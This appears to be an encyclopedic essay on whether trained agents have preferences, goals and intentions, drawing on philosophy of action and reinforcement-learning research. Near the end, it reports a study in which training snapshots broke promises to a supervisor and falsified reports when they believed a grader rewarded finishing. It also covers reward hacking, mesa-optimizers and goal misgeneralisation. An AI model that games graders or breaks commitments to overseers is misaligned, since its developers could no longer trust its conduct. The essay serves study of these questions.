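# Can intentions emerge from learned preferences? Goals, representation and agency in trained agents

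## What are preferences, goals and intentions?

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding some of their behaviour, or by using people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. This training changes the system internally, which changes how it behaves. People then naturally say that the system prefers some results to others, has goals, and even intends things. Whether these descriptions are literally true is an open question in both philosophy and machine learning. Philosophers of action have argued since the 1950s about what an intention is and whether it is anything more than wanting and believing. Machine-learning researchers can now inspect a trained system and alter the internal states that drive its behaviour, so they can test part of the question by experiment.

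In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated agent that another team had trained in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay near the top-right corner. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes that forced a choice between the two, it reached the cheese roughly 71 per cent of the time. To help distinguish preferences, goals and intentions, imagine a simplified version of this agent that moves one square at a time and reliably reaches the cheese, even in mazes it never met in training. What would have to be true of this agent for it to prefer cheese, to have cheese as a goal, and to intend to get the cheese?

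A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic, controls the agent. It turns numbers that describe the maze into a probability for each move. Along the way, it computes many intermediate values, called *activations*, which differ from one maze to the next. (The network that Mini and colleagues studied has 32,768 of them at a single stage about halfway through.) The arithmetic also depends on the network's parameters, about 3.5 million numbers in this case, which stay the same from maze to maze and change only during training. A *policy* is the rule that gives an agent's action in each situation; here the trained network is the policy. *Reward* is a number that the training program issues, for instance when the agent reaches the cheese, and uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that came before it. A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities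 for the next fragment of text. Developers commonly train it first on a large amount of writing and then on human judgements of its answers.

### Preference, desire and goal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", and a desire as an evaluation of one thing alone. Logicians write the preference as X ≻ Y and require that if X ≻ Y, then not Y ≻ X. Most theorists of rational choice also require transitivity, which means that if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z. They do so partly because a circular ranking gives no guidance about what to choose. A collector who ranked three stamps in a circle, and would pay ten cents for each step up, could keep paying a dealer forever to swap the same three stamps. Real people sometimes have circular preferences, so transitivity is better read as a standard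 for rankings that can guide choice than as a description of everyone's preferences.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to the mind. Most economists did not follow him, but the dispute matters for machines. If a preference is a pattern in choices, the cheese agent has one as soon as it regularly goes to the cheese when it could as easily have gone to something else, and we can establish this without looking inside the network. Reaching the cheese in a maze that contains nothing else shows very little. If a preference is an inner evaluation, the agent's choices are only evidence for it. Both views fit a broader definition of a preference as a ranking of outcomes or actions, which an agent may show in its choices or carry in an internal state.

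Philosophers use "desire" as a general word for wanting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The theory mentions belief because otherwise a woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. Rival theories base desire on pleasure, on the wanted thing seeming good, or on the way it keeps drawing one's attention. If pleasure is essential, the cheese agent can desire cheese only if it can feel, which we can't determine from its route through a maze.

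A goal is an outcome that organises an agent's behaviour, so that its actions together serve to bring the outcome about. Many preferences and desires do not organise behaviour in this way. People wish they had never been born, or prefer one lottery result to another, though they cannot act to bring about either. Behaviour is *goal-directed* when it depends on what the agent's actions lead to and on how much the agent values those results. If the corridor that leads to the cheese is blocked, a goal-directed agent takes another. An agent that had merely learned to keep turning right, in mazes where turning right happens to lead to cheese, would look just as purposeful until the layout changed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance" raises a further dispute over whether goals are really in the agent or only in a useful description of it.

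### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), from which much of the modern subject descends, Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they differ in what should change when a list and the basket disagree. If both lists have "butter" on them and the basket holds margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this difference *direction of fit* (Michael Thompson, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). A belief is like the detective's list because it is meant to match the world, while desires and intentions are like the shopper's list because the agent is meant to make the world match them.

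The cheese agent may well contain both sorts of state. Suppose some activations track the position of the cheese from maze to maze. If the cheese moves and these activations don't change, they are wrong, as the detective's list would be. Whatever keeps the agent moving until it reaches the cheese has the opposite direction of fit, because a gap between agent and cheese is a reason for the agent to move, not an error in the state. But a network's activations aren't labelled, and one group of them might do both jobs. Direction of fit also can't distinguish an intention from a desire, since both call for a change in the world, so something else must distinguish them.

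### Intending, acting intentionally, and aboutness

Intention is easy to confuse with *intentionality*, a technical term for the property of being about something. The belief that there is cheese in the corner is about the cheese and the corner, and so is the hope that there is. A pattern of activations could have intentionality because it represents the position of the cheese, even if the agent never intends anything. So we can't conclude that a system has intentions just because it has intentional states.

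*Intending* is a state of mind, and *acting intentionally* is a way of doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adds a third notion, the intention *with which* someone acts, as when a person types with the further intention of writing a sentence. It treats explaining what unifies the three as the main problem of the field. One appealing answer is that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do exactly that.

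*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues against this solution with a pair of video games. An ambidextrous player guides one missile with each hand, each towards its own target. There is a reward for hitting either target, but the player knows that nobody can hit both, because the machines shut down if both hits are about to happen together. Since both shots are difficult, playing both games at once is a sensible way to raise the odds of hitting one. Suppose the player hits target 1 through skill and by trying to, and so hits it intentionally. If the player also *intended* to hit it, they must equally have intended to hit target 2, since the two attempts were alike in every way that matters. It is irrational to have two intentions that one knows cannot both succeed, but the player did nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that the player hit target 1 intentionally without having intended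 to hit it, and intended only to try to hit each target. Hugh McCann objected that this answer multiplies states that resemble intentions, and some prefer to say that the demand for consistency can be overridden in cases like this one. If Bratman is right, evidence that an agent did something intentionally does not show what the agent intended.

### Are belief and desire enough?

For some years the leading view did not treat intention as a separate state. Davidson set out this view in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his example, a man comes home and flips a switch to turn on the light, and without knowing it also alerts a prowler. The man had a *pro attitude* (a broad term that covers wants, urges, moral views and passing fancies) towards turning on the light, and he believed that flipping the switch would do it. Davidson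 calls this pair of attitude and belief the *primary reason* for the action, and holds that it causes the action. The man had no such pair concerning the prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same event, but his reason explains that event as flipping the switch and not as alerting the prowler.

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. Davidson argues that the reason they acted on is the one that caused them to act. But an intention can cause the intended movement without making that movement intentional. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and having this intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, but he does not shake intentionally. Philosophers disagree about how to specify the right kind of causal path, and some think it cannot be done. Experiments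 on networks face the same problem, because they may show that an internal state causes a behaviour without showing whether the agent acts *on* that state.

In 1963 Davidson held that the phrase "the intention with which he did it" redescribes an action in terms of its reason and does not refer to a state. On that view, to act with an intention, the cheese agent would need only something that favours reaching the cheese, something that registers that this corridor leads there, and a suitable causal path from these two to its next step.

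Davidson himself came to think that this was wrong. A person may intend to write a book review before opening the book, so the intention exists without any action to redescribe. In the introduction to his collected essays, he admits that he had expected intending to be easy to explain in terms of the other notions, but found it the hardest part and ended up treating it as the basic notion. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, still defends the older view against the standard criticisms, but nobody has a conclusive argument that the critics accept.

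### What an intention does

*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) makes the fullest case that intention is a distinct mental state. Part of the argument contrasts intention with desire. A person can reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. Nor is intention simply the strongest desire, since people often settle on one of two equally attractive options and thereby gain a commitment that no desire gave them.

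Bratman points out that deliberation takes time and that people need to coordinate their actions with their own later actions and with those of others, so it is useful to form intentions in advance instead of deciding everything when the moment comes. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he works through the example of a traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening.

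The traveller's intention requires him to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. If Sunday comes and he has given it no thought, his plans are defective by their own standard. The intention, together with his other plans, also rules out some options. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has arranged to see an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before weighing his options. That leaves a cab and a bus. His ordinary desires matter only at this stage, when he weighs speed and convenience against cost. Suppose he settles on a cab at six. When he sees that it is six o'clock, he will normally go and try to get one without deciding again, because the intention controls what he does.

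People also tend not to reconsider an intention once they have formed it. The traveller does not keep asking himself whether to fly home on Sunday. If he learns that there is no flight, he has to think again, because nobody can rationally intend what he believes he cannot do. If he learns of a mildly attractive alternative, he may well ignore it. Bratman therefore accepts that it can be reasonable to act on an earlier intention even when reconsidering it would have led one to drop it. Reconsidering takes time, and other plans by now depend on the intention.

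Some critics of this view deny that rationality requires intentions to be consistent, beyond what the reasons for and against particular acts already require. Others ask why a spontaneous act should involve an intention if intentions are plans. Neither objection much weakens the description of what a plan does once an agent has one, which is the useful part for thinking about machines.

Bratman's account of intention does not mention bodies or feelings, and he soon applied it to artificial agents with two researchers from SRI International's Artificial Intelligence Center. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) specifies a design with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. One component proposes means to whatever the agent already intends. A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, so the agent doesn't have to spend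 time weighing them. An override reopens a plan when a conflicting option meets conditions the designer has set in advance. If the override fires too easily, the plans no longer save effort; if it hardly ever fires, the agent continues with plans it should have dropped. Engineers build a place for intentions into this design, but nobody builds one into a trained network, so the question is whether training can produce something that serves the same function. Some would also ask whether an agent that plans well enough has any use for it.

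### The question "Why?"

Anscombe approached intention through action. She described an intentional action as one to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person who replies "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question. Replying "For no particular reason" still answers it, though with little content. A man at a pump may explain that he is moving his arm to pump water, and pumping water to fill the house's supply, and each answer gives a wider description of the same action.

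The cheese agent cannot answer questions such as "Why did you do that?" This need not rule out its having intentions, since Anscombe also discusses intention in animals, but someone else would have to supply the reasons. A language model can answer the question fluently about almost anything, but its answer may have no connection with what produced the behaviour.

Anscombe did not explain intentional action by an inner state behind it, and some of her successors, including Thompson, hold that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it. If so, a network's activations are the wrong place to look for an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several difficulties for this position. Someone can intend today to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, with nothing to do about it in the meantime. And a walker who intends to take the shortest way home, but has taken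 a wrong turn, can hardly be on the way to doing so. These are not refutations, but most action theorists do treat intention as a state of mind, and the experimental question makes sense only if they are right. On their view, an intention is a state that commits an agent to a course of action, controls its conduct and constrains its further planning.

### Two readings and two steps

Calling a state inside a network "preference-shaped" could mean that training on reward, or on people's preferences, formed it. It could also mean that the state ranks outcomes, so that the agent goes for the higher-ranked one when it can. A state can fit either meaning without fitting the other. Reward formed whatever detects walls in the cheese agent, but a wall detector doesn't rank anything. A programmer could also type in a table with cheese at the top, which would rank outcomes without any training. The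 difference is even clearer in language models, because the preferences used in training belong to the people who gave the judgements. A state formed by those judgements isn't necessarily a preference of the model's.

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire closely links history and job. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The theory fits the cheese agent badly, although it sounds well suited to machines. A program outside the network registers that the agent has reached the cheese and issues the reward, so the network's own representation of cheese, if it has one, doesn't need to play any part in driving the learning. After training, there is no learning for that representation to drive.

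A learned preference leads to an intention in two steps, from preference to goal and from goal to intention, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the other. A preference becomes a goal only if the agent's ranking of options guides what it does. A language model that could grade any two answers but did nothing to bring about the better one would have a ranking but no goal.

An intention requires commitment as well as a goal. Suppose the cheese agent does have cheese as a goal and is in a maze with two pieces at equal distances. It sets off towards the piece on the left. After a few squares, somebody moves the other piece so that it is slightly nearer than the left-hand one. An agent that works out the best move afresh at every square will turn round. An agent that has settled on the left-hand piece will carry on unless the change is big enough to justify reconsidering, and it will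 fit its other plans around that choice. Both agents reach cheese reliably and have cheese as a goal, but the agent that turns round has shown no sign of an intention to get the piece on the left.

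## How does training put preferences into a network?

The cheese agent starts with random parameters and wanders. After millions of moves, it heads for the cheese. A training program runs the agent, issues rewards and adjusts the parameters by a fixed rule. Any preferences the agent ends up with come from applying that rule repeatedly, not from anyone writing "cheese is better than no cheese" into the network.

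### How reward changes a policy

Take an agent that has only two buttons to press. In *Gradient Bandit*, which implements a method from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent has a number H(a) for each action a. The textbook calls these numbers action preferences. A formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(H(a)) / (sum of exp(H(b)) over all actions b)

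When the agent takes an action A and receives a reward R, the training program changes every H:

- H(A) goes up by α × (R − baseline) × (1 − P(A)).
- H(a), for each other action, goes down by α × (R − baseline) × P(a).

Here α is the step size, and the baseline is usually the average reward so far. Suppose both numbers start at 0, so each button has a probability of 50 per cent. The agent presses the first button and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, H rises by 0.5 for the first button and falls by 0.5 for the second. The gap between them is now 1, so softmax gives the first button a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent. If the agent presses it again and gets another reward of 1, the probability rises to about 82 per cent.

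The rule comes from asking which small change in the numbers would raise the expected reward fastest. The answer, estimated from a single try, is the reward multiplied by the gradient of log P(A), and for softmax that gradient is 1 − P(A) for the chosen action and −P(a) for the others. In a neural network the parameters take the place of the Hs:

new parameters = old parameters + α × (R − baseline) × gradient of log P(A in this situation)

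*Policy gradient* methods adjust each parameter according to how strongly it affects the probability of the action the agent just took. In a maze, the reward comes only after many moves, and the simplest versions of these methods credit every move that preceded it, including useless ones. Useful moves become more likely than useless ones only on average, over many mazes.

Nothing in such a network has to represent the reward. The training program used the reward of 1 in its calculations, but the policy never received it as an input. The Hs don't record it either, since a reward of 101 with a baseline of 100 would have produced exactly the same values. *Gradient Bandits*, a set of notes on the same chapter, quotes the textbook's remark that "the preference has no interpretation in terms of reward". Only the differences between the Hs affect what the agent does, so adding 1,000 to all of them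 doesn't change its behavior, as a lecture from McGill University points out.

The numbers rank the two actions, so they count as preferences in a thin sense. But one action can rank higher even when both have equally good results. If both buttons always pay 1 and training uses no baseline, the probability of whichever button the agent happens to press first still jumps to 73 per cent.

### Designs that store a ranking

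Other methods do learn a *value function*, which estimates the reward that will follow each situation, or each action in a situation. If the cheese gives a reward of 1 and each step of delay reduces value by a tenth, then the square next to the cheese has a value of 0.9, the square before it 0.81, and so on back through the maze. An agent that stores a value for each possible move from each square, and always makes the move with the highest value, consults a ranking every time it acts. This is called model-free choice because the agent doesn't need to predict where its moves will lead. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh contrast value-based methods with policy-gradient methods, which choose actions without computing such estimates.

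Many agents have both parts. In an *actor-critic* design, a policy (the actor) chooses the moves, and a value function (the critic) supplies the baseline during training. Once training ends, the critic no longer affects the agent's behaviour, so a trained system can contain a good ranking of situations that it does not use to choose its moves.

For a task like giving a helpful answer, nobody knows how to write a program that issues the right reward. Developers instead show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a second network, the *reward model*, to their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the fitting adjusts the scores so that

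P(a over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88 per cent. The arithmetic, including the size of the update, is the same as for the two buttons, but these scores are for finished answers and another program reads them.

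The formula also imposes an order that the judges' preferences may not have. If people choose a over b 73 per cent of the time and b over c 73 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that they will choose a over c 88 per cent of the time. If they in fact mostly choose c over a, their preferences form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce, so the fitted model omits it.

### What is left in a language model

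The usual next stage, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out, puts the reward model in the place of the environment. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty holds the language model close to its starting point:

maximise: average score − β × divergence from the original model

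Developers then release the language model without the reward model. Only the changes to the language model's parameters remain from the human comparisons, and they make some answers more likely than before. The language model may have learned something resembling the scores, if that helped it write answers that scored well, but the training procedure doesn't require it.

A second method, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the reward model. It relies on a fact about the penalised problem above: the best possible policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Running this backwards, one can calculate a score from the two probabilities:

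r(answer) = β × log(new probability / original probability) + a constant

Substituting this into the sigmoid formula gives a rule for training the language model directly on the comparisons. Suppose training doubles the probability of answer a and halves that of answer b. With β = 1, the original and new models together imply that people would choose a over b 80 per cent of the time. Calculating this ranking takes both models, but the released system contains only the new one. The ranking describes how far training moved the probabilities, and the model does not have to look it up before answering.

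A model can also rank answers well without answering well itself. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) reviews studies of both methods in which the score kept rising while the quality of the answers stalled or fell. In one study, a model's ranking accuracy correlated with how often its own answers won comparisons only while the model stayed close to its starting point. Better ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model will produce what it ranks highly.

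### Many dispositions or a learned search

The update rule determines which actions become more probable, but not what forms inside the network to make them so. There are two well-known accounts of this.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that agents trained by policy gradients generally will not come to want reward. By the essay's test, an agent wants reward if it reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. For example, a trainer might press a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to bin rubbish, and Turner expects this to happen by strengthening the computations for spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button produces the rewards. But training has never strengthened a tendency to go for the button,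 so Turner does not expect the robot to press it.

One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every maze, training also selects for reaching red things. And evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it.

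Turner restricted the claim to policy-gradient methods. A method that tries every action in every state and stores the values would find a huge reward on the other side of the world and send the agent to get it. People still dispute how special such cases are, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *Two notions of a goal* separates two things that people call a goal: the success metric that shapes an agent's dispositions, and the target state towards which the agent steers. Once an agent stops learning, it still steers towards a target state, but the success metric no longer shapes its dispositions.

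Turner and Quintin Pope extended the idea in what they call *shard theory*. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their view that human values are influences on decisions that reinforcement builds up and particular contexts activate. In their example, retold in *Shard Theory*, a baby who likes juice first learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and eventually to model where it might be. On this view, a trained network would also contain many such "shards", each active in some situations and not in others. An agent that mostly goes to the cheese but sometimes to the top-right corner looks like a mild case of this. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly predicts that the programs networks learn will often behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb.

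In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described a different possibility, that training might produce a network that itself carries out a search. They call a system an *optimizer* only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. The person who designed it was one. Training searches through possible parameters, and if it finds a network that also searches, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever objective led to good performance in training. If all the doors in the training mazes are red, a network that searches for routes to doors does as well as one that searches for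 routes to red things, but the second would do worse if the doors were blue.

Why would training produce a search at all? Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search pays when situations vary a lot, and they offer a toy model. Suppose training has a total effort P to spend on N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do an amount x of searching for itself costs f(x), and the rest of the effort goes on tuning rules, spread over all N kinds. The best x then maximises

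(P − f(x)) / N + x

For illustration, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and search raises the total only from 50 to 50.5. With ten kinds, the best x is 5, and search raises the total from 10 to 12.5. But search also takes time to run, and much of the machinery may have to be in place before any of it helps, so training by small improvements might never produce it.

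In both accounts, the trained agent's goal can differ from the reward, and even a shard for finding juice may involve some search. The accounts differ over whether a single explicit objective governs what the agent does across situations. The evidence on this is patchy. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a planning mechanism inside a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, so training can produce something like search. This doesn't establish whether such a network also stores a separate objective, as the definition of an optimizer requires.

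### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on the difference between reward and goal used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

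In training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every level. The update rule uses only the agent's actions and the rewards that follow, so it had no basis for favouring one goal over the other. The outcome depended instead on the network and the learning algorithm, for which moving right was apparently easier to learn than finding a coin.

The remedy fits this explanation. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents ignored it far less often in the tests. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes concentrating training on levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the maximum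 possible, since the two goals tend to lead to different behaviour in those levels. Reward can therefore teach an agent to want the coin, provided that wanting the coin brings more reward in the training levels than wanting the right-hand end.

It's less clear that "move right" is *the* goal of these agents. Even those trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often in the tests than they would have if it were invisible, so they weren't entirely indifferent to it. Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the agent that evaluates its situation. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor, the part that chooses moves, carried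 on through it in all 114 cases. The critic and the actor had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward and training run, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic's values would have given the wrong answer.

The paper's formal test for whether an agent has a goal compares how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some reward function with how probable it is if it is merely following a fixed rule. In a small grid, an agent that reliably went to where the goal used to be was classed as goal-pursuing with a probability of 0.9999, whereas one that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere scored 0.07. The calculation becomes intractable in environments as large as CoinRun. The CoinRun experiment also doesn't settle whether the agent's behaviour comes from shards or search, since an agent can be disposed to keep moving right without doing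 any search, and Langosco and colleagues say that they have not demonstrated mesa-optimisation.

### How a training history shapes goals

The CoinRun agents were trained on one task, but language models go through several kinds of training in turn. To study the effect of such sequences, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents to reach a different object. Finally, they tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

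Training had not required these agents to choose consistently between objects, but they largely did. Brown and Young gave each object a score, using the same sigmoid formula as a reward model, and the scores predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Judged by their choices, rewarding the agents for reaching one object at a time had produced something close to a ranking of all the objects, including some they had never seen.

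The ranking also carried traces of the agent's history. To model this, Brown and Young assumed that an agent values each colour and each shape separately and adds the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed level, and then stops. A stripped-down version, with the level set at 1 and all features equally easy to learn, shows what follows:

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Black |
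|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the agent keeps its liking for red although red no longer earns anything. "Cross" already supplies half of the required value, so "black" ends at half the value it would otherwise have reached. This agent should favour a red ring over a black one, even though its latest training was with black. Brown and Young found all of these effects in their agents. Their full model has 57 adjustable numbers shared by 298 agents. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the choices of agents with two.

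The results come from one architecture and one learning algorithm, with a single run for each training sequence. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences. The details also don't generalise from one maze to another. Shape generally mattered more than colour to these agents, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Still, the success of a simple sum over features is consistent with the shard picture, in which an agent's apparent goal is the combined effect of several learned attractions.

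### Can reward itself become the goal?

Turner's essay explicitly left open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may tend to reason about them before it receives any reward. Reward can then strengthen that tendency.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that seeks to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the team changed the model's beliefs about what each wanted. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles,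 in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish only by using it.

A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap also widened on a second task, which involved falsifying reports. On average, it grew in tests of harmless habits too, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, though the growth was clear on some tests and slight on others. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that later snapshots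 had absorbed the documents better, and found none sufficient.

So reward strengthened useful habits in this run, but it also made the model's behavior depend increasingly on what the model believed would earn reward. This is evidence against an unqualified prediction that trained agents will be indifferent to reward, but it doesn't show that the model was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The model was still finishing tasks, and the measure can't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some contexts and not others, roughly as shard theory would predict.

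They also cite a result from Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information out of a network's activations, showed that the model distinguished internally between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. When researchers pushed the activations away from the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Unlike the two-button agent, which didn't need to represent its reward, this network represents the process that issues the reward, and that representation affects what the model does.

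### Telic states

All of these experiments test what an agent does in given situations. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) proposes that an agent's goals determine which situations count as the same for it. In reinforcement learning, the designer normally supplies a list of possible states and a reward at the start. On this proposal, the agent's goal comes first, and the states follow from it.

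Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, illustrate this with a walk to the park. If you only want to get there, all six routes are equivalent and form one group. If you also want a coffee on the way, they form two, those that pass the café and those that don't. Each group is a *telic state*, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose.

Amir and colleagues define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions are equivalent if each is at least as good as the other, and a telic state is a complete set of equivalent distributions. Every policy produces a distribution of experiences, so each policy also belongs to a telic state. Learning means adjusting the policy until the experiences it produces are statistically closer to those in a preferred telic state.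 A goal in this sense is a preference ranking, and it becomes an outcome that organises behaviour only after this learning.

Sorting experiences into sets this way requires a transitive ranking, but people's choices are sometimes circular. In an earlier paper, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) reply that people decide on the basis of a few sampled experiences, so someone with a consistent ranking can make inconsistent choices by chance. This reply doesn't cover people whose ranking really is circular.

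The 2024 paper applies the idea to data from rats. Each rat sniffed an odour and then poked its nose into one of two wells for sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would pay, another that only the right would, and a third that either would. Unannounced, one well gave either a larger drop or a quicker one, and this changed from one block of trials to the next. Amir and colleagues scored each rat's history by

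[β₁ × (big − small drops) + β₂ × (short − long delays) + β₃ × (right − left pokes)] / number of trials

and looked for the weights, with their squares adding up to 1, that made the score as high as possible. They treated these weights as the rat's goal. Compared with simulated rats that chose sides at random, the real ones had significantly larger weights for big drops and short delays, but not for either side.

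The comparison shows only that the rats got more large and early drops than chance would give them. With a score of this form, the best weights are always the three differences, rescaled, so the method would assign a "goal" to almost anything that presses levers, including the random choosers. The comparison doesn't directly show how the rats represent their situation. The only result that suggests anything about their internal processes is from reaction times. In the single rat that the paper presents in detail, reaction times lengthened as its score rose and showed no consistent relation to the number of trials it had done.

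The proposal does suggest something to look for in a trained network. An agent whose goal is the coin has to distinguish levels with a coin from levels without one, whereas an agent whose goal is the right-hand end can treat them alike. The CoinRun critic treated them alike, giving both about the same value. But the network's earlier stages may well have registered the coin. Amir and colleagues expect the same pattern in brains, where experiences that serve a goal equally well should look different at the sensory level and become more alike at later, more conceptual stages of processing.

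## When does an internal state represent a goal?

A trained agent can reach the cheese every time without representing cheese as its goal, because the internal state that makes it move can lead it there without being about cheese. A heart distributes oxygen around the body, and nobody thinks it contains an instruction to do so. So once we find a state that drives an agent's behaviour, we still have to ask whether it represents the outcome.

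### What a representation has to do

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that what makes a physical state work as a representation is a different question from what it represents. His *Job Description Challenge* is to state what something must do inside a system to count as a representation, as we might for a pump. A good answer has to include the things we ordinarily call representations, such as maps and compass needles, without including almost everything else. Ramsey thinks scientists often apply the term too broadly, because they treat a brain cell as representing whatever reliably makes it fire. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but we don't say that its job is to represent them. Other philosophers think Ramsey is too quick to deny that such brain cells are representations.

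Nearly all of Ramsey's examples concern how the world is. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) poses the same challenge for *directive states*, which shape what a system does. Desires and intentions are directive states that represent something. Blueprints are examples outside the mind, as are the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner that show people where to stand. But a directive state may also be a *trigger*, which reliably causes one behaviour without representing anything. For example, when a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, it releases a chemical that makes a muscle more likely to contract. Saying that the neuron also represents the command "contract!" explains nothing more.

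### Ward's criterion

Ward starts from what we gain by calling something a representation. I can recognise a bagel in bad light or half hidden behind a cup, and I can think about one when none is in the room. My state stays the same while the stimulation varies, so it helps to describe the state as about a bagel rather than a pattern of light. With directive states, the outcome stays the same while the behaviour varies. A single state in a monkey's premotor cortex can lead to different finger movements depending on the shape of the object and the starting position of the hand, all of which end in a grasp. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Mentioning the outcome explains what these behaviours have in common.

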